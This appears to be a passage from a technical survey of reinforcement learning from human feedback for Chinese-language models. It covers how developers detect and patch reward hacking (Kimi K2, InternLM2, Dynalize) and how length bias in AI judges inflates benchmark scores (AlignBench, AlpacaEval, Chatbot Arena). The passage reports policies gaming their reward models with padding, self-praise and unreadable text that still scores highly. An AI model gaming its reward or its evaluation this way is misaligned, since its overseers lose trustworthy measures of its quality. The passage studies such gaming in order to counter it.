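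Suppose the threshold is 50% and the budget for a problem is 1,100 tokens. A correct answer of 1,500 tokens gets no reward if the policy solves the problem in seven of eight attempts, but keeps its full reward if the policy solves it in only two of eight. Moonshot added the phase without a budget because models trained under rigid limits didn't benefit from longer reasoning later. On Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on performance. Toggle depends on knowing which answers are correct, so it doesn't directly solve the length problem in open-ended chat.

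### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot's earlier *Kimi K2* describes a way to update the grader continuously instead of waiting until monitoring detects a problem. The grader is the part of the model that compares and ranks answers. Moonshot calls it the critic, although it does a different job from the critic in PPO. The critic first learned to judge from public and in-house preference data during supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept training it on the policy's answers to prompts whose results a program or other check could verify.

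For example, the policy might write a short, correct solution to a math problem and a long, wrong one. If the critic ranks the long one higher, the check reveals the error, and training can correct it. Because the answers come from the current policy, the critic is also trained on the policy's latest behavior. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks.

Moonshot also used code to verify instructions about length and style, so the critic could learn whether a Chinese answer kept to 200 characters. But code cannot determine which of two condolence messages is kinder, or whether a user who set no limit would prefer 200 characters or 400. On such questions, the critic still relies on its preference data, its rubrics, and whatever carries over from checkable tasks.

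The transfer could even be harmful. If failed solutions are usually longer, as they were in MiniMax's late training, the critic might learn to penalize length and underrate a full travel plan. If longer reasoning is usually correct, it might learn to favor length. Moonshot reports no comparison with a fixed critic. On Moonshot's private Chinese benchmark, Kimi K2 won 59.6% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V3 and lost 16.9%, but that result reflects all of its training, and Moonshot gives no answer lengths.

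*Cooper* (2025) provides some support for updating a grader this way. Its method trains the policy and reward model together, using rules that identify correct answers with high precision. The paper reports that updating the reward model during training reduced reward hacking. Like Moonshot's updates, the method needs tasks with checkable answers.

### InternLM2's rounds and patches

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes an approach that also covers tasks without checkable answers. The team ran three rounds of PPO and used what it learned from each to revise the reward model in two ways, which it called the fast path and the slow path.

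The fast path fixed specific faults. After each round, the developers looked for reward hacking in the policy's answers, where it was easier to spot because training had pushed the policy towards high-scoring answers. They built preference pairs from answers written early and late in the round, presumably marking the earlier answer as better where the later one showed the fault. They report that 20 to 100 pairs were enough to largely stop the reward model from rewarding a given pattern.

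This is tiny compared with the 2.4 million pairs in the main dataset. It could plausibly be enough if the two answers in each pair are otherwise similar, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where a small share of formatting pairs created a strong preference for bold text. But early and late answers may differ in many ways. If the late answer is also more accurate, marking it as worse could teach the reward model to penalise accuracy.

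The slow path was meant for general improvement. Professional annotators compared answers from the SFT model and from early and late stages of PPO, so the reward model learned from the kinds of answers that training produces. Labelling took time, and each round started with whatever labels were ready, so labels for the latest answers might not be included in the next round. The fast path partly made up for this delay.

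InternLM2's developers also discouraged runaway scores. They added a penalty to the reward model's loss that rises steeply as a score x approaches −5 or 5:

−(log(x + 5) + log(5 − x))

This keeps the scale similar across versions of the reward model, so the team did not have to retune PPO after each update. Before each policy's first update, the team also trained PPO's critic for 50 steps so that it could learn to predict rewards.

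The team says these rounds helped keep its PPO training stable. It doesn't name the faults it patched, report how common they were before and after, or give separate results for Chinese.

### New faults after a patch

Baldo and colleagues tested whether retraining a reward model on known faults is enough to prevent reward hacking. They took replies from their counselling run and paired high-scoring ones that showed none of the identified faults with ones that showed at least one. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original model. When they trained a policy on the new model, the reward again rose while the outside benchmark score fell, and most of the faults were new.

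InternLM2's patches may well have removed the patterns they targeted, but this experiment suggests that one round of patching might not be enough. Similarly, a length penalty can strengthen another shortcut. Test accuracies were also almost identical, so they did not indicate the different faults that appeared later.

Baldo and colleagues' alternative, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties during training:

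r′ = r − λ · (number of listed faults in the answer)

Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their scores and can add one fault to the list. A smaller Qwen model checks every answer for the listed faults, and each fault lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. The system drops a fault from the list once it no longer appears in the answers.

| Outside benchmark score | Best during training | At the end |
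|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize limited the decline but did not eliminate it. GLM 5.2, which had listed the faults, also judged the counselling benchmark, so it might have favoured answers without them. However, Kimi K3's scores showed a similar advantage for Dynalize, 4.06 to 3.54 at the end. The researchers did not test the method in Chinese or confirm the gains with human readers.

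A fault has to become fairly common before such a system finds it. Dynalize samples two answers to each of 16 prompts and requires evidence from at least two prompts. If a fault appears independently in 1% of answers, a single check has about a 4% chance of meeting that requirement. The chance rises to 47% if the fault appears in 5% of answers and 99% if it appears in 20%. Rare faults such as language mixing are therefore easier to find with prompts chosen to trigger them, as in the last stage of GLM-4.5's reinforcement learning.

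### Reports from 2026

Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek now all use generative reward models for general tasks, but they guard against reward hacking in different ways. Zhipu's *GLM-5* describes no updates to the reward models during general training. But Zhipu uses both conventional and generative reward models, and comparing their scores is one way to notice reward hacking. If the conventional model's scores keep rising while the generative model's stay flat, the policy may be exploiting the conventional model.

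For Kimi K2.5, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics suited to different contexts to prevent the policy from overfitting to a single set of preferences. The reward models also assess whether an answer has an appropriate level of detail, so they can penalize padding. Using several rubrics should make it harder for the policy to raise its reward with a single phrase or format, but it would not remove a bias that all the rubrics share.

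DeepSeek-V4's policy is its own grader, so the grader changes whenever the policy does. The developers report that this setup makes scoring highly robust and needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. However, the grader may still develop the same biases as the policy. If the policy starts adding a summary to every Chinese answer, it may also start favoring those summaries when it grades. Human judgments of recent answers could reveal the problem, provided the annotators don't favor the summaries too.

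## Length bias in AI judges on Chinese benchmarks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers often test a trained policy with an LLM judge. The test is misleading if the judge and the reward model both favour length. Suppose a policy learns to write 150 more tokens per answer because its reward model scores longer answers higher, although the extra text adds no information. A judge that adds 0.3 points per 100 tokens will raise the policy's benchmark score by 0.45, so the answers will seem to have improved.

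Judges and reward models often share a preference for longer answers because developers train both on human comparisons. Some teams also use a judge to label preference pairs. Wen and colleagues' GPT-4o labels favoured longer Chinese answers despite an instruction to disregard length. A policy trained on such labels could learn to write longer answers and score higher for them if GPT-4o also graded the benchmark.

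### AlignBench's questions and scoring

*AlignBench* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2023) describes a test scored by an AI judge that the developers of ChatGLM, Qwen and DeepSeek have all used. Several of the researchers also worked on ChatGLM's RLHF. The 683 Chinese questions, in eight categories, come from an online chat service and from researchers. To keep the test hard, the team had three chat models answer a larger pool of questions and discarded the half with the highest average scores.

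Each question has a reference answer that GPT-4 drafted and people corrected. For questions that depend on specialist knowledge, annotators also searched the web and recorded their evidence. The judge in the original experiments was gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4. It compared each answer with the reference, scored four or five qualities from 1 to 10, and then gave an overall score on the same scale.

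The grading rules give the reference answer a score of 8. An answer with a fundamental factual error must get 1 or 2, one about as good as the reference gets 7 or 8, and only a clearly better one gets 9 or 10. Correctness and meeting the user's needs count most.

The published totals equal the mean of two numbers, a model's average for mathematics and logic and its average for the other six categories, rather than a simple average over the 683 questions. Mathematics and logic therefore count for a quarter each, and writing for a twelfth.

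### Agreement with people

To test the judge, Liu and colleagues had annotators rate eight models' answers to 400 of the questions, 3,200 answers in all. The annotators saw the same references as the judge. The table shows the average correlation between human and judge scores among answers to the same question, and how often the annotators and the judge ranked two answers in the same order, ignoring ties.

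| Category | Correlation within questions | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Professional knowledge | 0.74 | 80% |
| Logic | 0.62 | 79% |
| Mathematics | 0.68 | 77% |
| Writing | 0.54 | 70% |
| Open-ended questions | 0.54 | 68% |
| All eight categories | 0.64 | 75% |

The models' average scores agreed far more closely, with a correlation of 0.998. But the eight models ranged from GPT-4 to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and even a judge with a strong length bias could correctly rank models that differ so much in quality. An SFT model and the policy trained from it are much closer, so a small bias could decide which scores higher.

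Agreement was lowest on writing and open-ended questions, where answers can seldom be judged on correctness alone and length can influence the score more. The detailed rules didn't help much there. A simpler prompt without them ranked answers in the same order as people did in 71% of writing pairs, slightly more often than AlignBench's own prompt. None of these figures measures length bias directly, since the annotators may also have favoured longer answers.

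### What the references and criteria catch

The paper's evidence on padding is a single example, in which a model had to integrate xⁿ from 0 to 1. The model worked through five values of n, guessed an incorrect general formula and offered a proof by induction. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 gave this answer 7 points and praised its reasoning. With AlignBench's criteria, GPT-4 gave it 2 for correctness and 3 overall. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that separate criteria reduce verbosity bias, but they list the bias among problems for future research.

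The judge relies heavily on the reference. In one case, the reference wrongly named Japan as the country with the largest economy bordering China, and the judge marked down a model that correctly answered India. GPT-4 itself answered India when asked directly. A good reference should therefore help the judge catch an error in a long answer, if the reference covers the point.

Padding often adds claims that the reference doesn't cover. For another question, about when the modern Olympic Games began, the reference is just "1896". A model gave the year, then added that more than 30 countries took part and that the atmosphere was competitive. According to the paper, only 13 countries took part. The judge still gave the answer 9, one point more than the reference's score, on the grounds that the background information improved understanding.

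Some of the criteria also encourage length. The judge scores writing and role play, 191 questions in all, partly on "richness", which includes depth, detailed explanations and examples. The clarity criterion, which mentions concise language, applies mainly to the factual categories. The paper describes good answers to open-ended questions as "long, detailed, and highly related". Many users want detail in such answers, but these instructions give a judge little reason to penalise a policy for including too much.

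A comparison of two GPT-4 versions suggests that richness scores may partly track answer length. The newer version, gpt-4-1106-preview, beat gpt-4-0613 by 1.18 points on richness, but by only 0.33 on correctness and 0.15 on clarity. On AlpacaEval's English instructions, the newer version's answers were 80% longer. The newer version may also have given more useful detail, so this is only weak evidence of length bias.

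A tester could check for length bias by submitting each reference to the judge as if it were a model's answer, then submitting it again with a needless summary or paragraph of background. If the padded copies scored higher on average, the judge would be rewarding length.

### ChatGLM's scores beside its human comparison

Hou and colleagues tested ChatGLM-32B on AlignBench with gpt-4-0613 as the judge. Human evaluators also compared the PPO policy with the SFT model on 400 other Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight areas. Two of them judged each pair and could readily call a tie, so that a win would indicate a clear advantage.

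| | AlignBench, SFT | AlignBench, DPO | AlignBench, PPO | People preferred PPO | Tie | People preferred SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 6.37 | 6.68 | 6.75 | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Open-ended questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 | 16% | 70% | 14% |
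| Logic | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 | 20% | 64% | 16% |

Both evaluations found that PPO helped with writing and did almost nothing for mathematics. In the human comparison, PPO won 20 creative writing pairs and lost 4, but won 8 mathematics pairs and lost 7. Hou and colleagues think the reward model suits creative tasks better because human preferences reflect style and formatting more than careful reasoning. Length bias would produce a similar pattern, because a longer story may seem more thorough, whereas a wrong result usually decides a mathematics comparison.

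The researchers warn that longer answers may explain part of the AlignBench gain in creative writing, since GPT-4 tends to score them higher. Compared with the SFT model, ChatGLM-32B wrote answers that were 24% longer after PPO and 34% longer after DPO.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gain length could explain, if those averages also hold for AlignBench. DPO added 105 tokens and raised the total by 0.31 points. If length explained that entire gain, the judge would be adding about 0.30 points per 100 tokens, and PPO's extra 74 tokens would account for 0.22 of its 0.38-point gain, leaving 0.16 unexplained. But the improvement in logic alone contributed 0.15 points to PPO's total, because logic makes up a quarter of the total, and people saw little difference in logic. The unexplained part may therefore be a real improvement that the human comparison missed, or chance variation on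 92 questions.

The smaller model provides better evidence that RLHF can raise the score without adding length. ChatGLM-6B's answers became 7% shorter after PPO, yet its total rose from 4.58 to 4.90 and its writing score from 6.72 to 7.13.

Hou and colleagues also argue that PPO produces better answers with less redundancy, because the 32B policy trained with PPO scored higher than the one trained with DPO and wrote shorter answers. The category scores weaken this argument. The DPO policy, which wrote the longest answers, scored slightly higher in writing, role play and open-ended questions. PPO's overall lead came mostly from logic and Chinese understanding.

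PPO won about two-thirds of the non-tied pairs in the human comparison, which supports a real improvement. However, the researchers did not adjust the comparison for length, so the annotators' own preference for longer answers may account for some of those wins.

### Writing-Zero's conflicting scores

Two automatically scored tests gave opposite results for the policies that Jia and colleagues trained for Chinese writing. One was WritingBench, a public benchmark covering 100 kinds of writing, and the other was an in-house set of 211 user requests.

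| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base model trained with the scalar reward | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base model trained with the generative reward (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Quark's SFT model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| SFT model trained with the scalar reward | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| SFT model trained with the generative reward (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |
| Qwen3-32B-Instruct | 8.64 | 3.32 |
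| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 | 3.20 |

The policy whose answers became largely unreadable during training got the highest WritingBench score, 8.87. Jia and colleagues treat this score as inflated by reward hacking and conclude that the benchmark is vulnerable to it. The failure is serious because the benchmark ranked that policy above DeepSeek-R1. But it doesn't establish that length was the cause, since the policy's self-praise may have raised the score instead.

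The in-house scorer was a reward model that the team trained on human preferences between earlier answers to the test requests. It may have learned those annotators' tastes, including a dislike of appended explanations. The generative reward's instructions also discouraged unnecessary text, so Writing-Zero's 3.84 could be higher because its reward and its test shared a preference. The team found a correlation between the scorer and human judgments but doesn't give its size.

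The two tests agree well except on the two policies trained directly from the base model. Their rank correlation is only 0.21 over all eight models, but 0.94 without those two. Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that a benchmark can rank ordinary models sensibly and still fail on a policy whose text reinforcement learning has made unusual.

People compared only the policies trained from the SFT model, and their judgments weakly favoured Writing-R1. Of these policies, the scalar-trained one again led on WritingBench, while Writing-R1 led on the in-house test. A blind human comparison of Writing-Zero and its scalar-trained counterpart would test the larger disagreement between the two benchmarks.

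### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval asks a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 English instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* fits a formula to the judge's choices, then removes the part due to length. The probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x is

σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((ℓ_m − ℓ_b)/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here θ measures a model's general strength, φ is the effect of length, and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The function tanh levels off, so a very large difference counts little more than a moderately large one. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. Setting the length term to zero gives

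length-controlled win rate = 100 · average of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Suppose two models are equally good, φ is 0.6, and one model's answers are always longer by s. Without the last term, the longer answers win 61% of the time, while the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The researchers tested the correction by asking models to be brief or detailed. The uncorrected win rate of GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, ranged from 22.9% with the brief prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one, while the corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Models with short answers mostly gained from the correction, and the largest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. This fits the suspicion that some of those models had learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. The improved match with Chatbot Arena rankings was measured on 38 models and fell just short of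 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The correction can create a new loophole. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, so the controlled win rate was 25.9%, compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Adding a small penalty on φ lowered the controlled rate to 12.2%, because the penalty makes the formula attribute results to the model before it attributes them to length.

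The method also needs both long and short answers from each model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out.

 

A reward-hacked policy could easily fail this requirement. If it adds a similar summary to every answer, its answers are all longer than the baseline's by about the same amount. The length term is then nearly constant, and the formula cannot distinguish it from the model's general strength. The penalty on φ shifts some of the padding's effect from the length term to the strength term, where it counts as quality. Asking the policy for shorter and longer answers as well would supply the missing variation.

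### Style-controlled rankings

In 2024, the research group then running Chatbot Arena added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind its rankings, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

σ( θ_A − θ_B + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄ )

The four z values compare the two answers' numbers of tokens, headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, the researchers divide the difference between the two counts by their sum, then normalise the result. Before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. The ranking uses only the θ values, so it estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same style.

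Length had a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, which means much of the apparent preference for lists came from the length of the answers containing them. Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes a later extension that also controls for emojis and emotional tone.

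This measure of length, like a percentage difference, suits comparisons across tokenizers. A bilingual ranking would still need separate length coefficients for Chinese and English if voters in the two languages respond differently to length.

Like other corrections for length, both methods remove some credit for useful detail. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials to measure the effect of length itself.

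### Style control and judges in Chinese

The closest Chinese counterpart is a voting site run by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports tens of thousands of votes from users recruited largely through Chinese social media. In a sample of about 2,000 prompts, 68% were requests for information, 13% were requests for writing and fewer than 2% were mathematics problems.

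The researchers controlled for the same four features as LMSYS. The models' scores moved closer together, and some systems with long or heavily formatted answers dropped from the top. This is evidence that length and style correlate with Chinese users' votes, but Zheng and colleagues warn against treating them as the cause. They read a sample of answers and found that the well-formatted ones were usually also more comprehensive.

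The site's voting buttons may give length more influence on votes. Users can rate an answer as slightly or much better, and only 15% of votes were ties, compared with 36% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. Some users who would otherwise have called a tie may have chosen the answer that looked more thorough.

These votes come from people, so they don't measure the bias of AI judges. Wen and colleagues' GPT-4o labels are more direct evidence for Chinese, though they aren't a controlled test.

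AlignBench no longer has one standard judge. *COIG-P* reran many models with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the judge, while the *Subjective Evaluation Guidance* for OpenCompass, a testing platform at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lets users choose GPT-4 or another model. Scores from different judges are not comparable, since one judge may favour length more than another. A developer should therefore score the SFT model and the trained policy with the same version of the same judge.

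The platform's own paper, *OpenCompass* (2026), describes open-ended grading in which a judge compares each answer with one from a leading closed model on qualities including relevance, fluency, logic and innovation. Because every answer has a baseline, a developer could apply the length-controlled formula directly to these comparisons. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) present the same laboratory's open judge, which can also serve as a reward model. Anyone who trains a policy with it should use a different judge for the final test.

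AlignBench gives each answer a separate score, so its correction would take a slightly different form. For each question, a developer could subtract the SFT model's score and length from the trained policy's and fit

change in score = a + c · tanh(change in length / s)

where a is the estimated gain at equal length. In a hypothetical run, the average score rises by 0.38, c is 0.3 and the tanh term averages 0.4. Length then accounts for 0.12 points, and a is 0.26. The estimate needs some questions on which the new answer is shorter, and it should use characters for Chinese and a separate fit for each category, because a longer story and a longer calculation may affect the judge differently.
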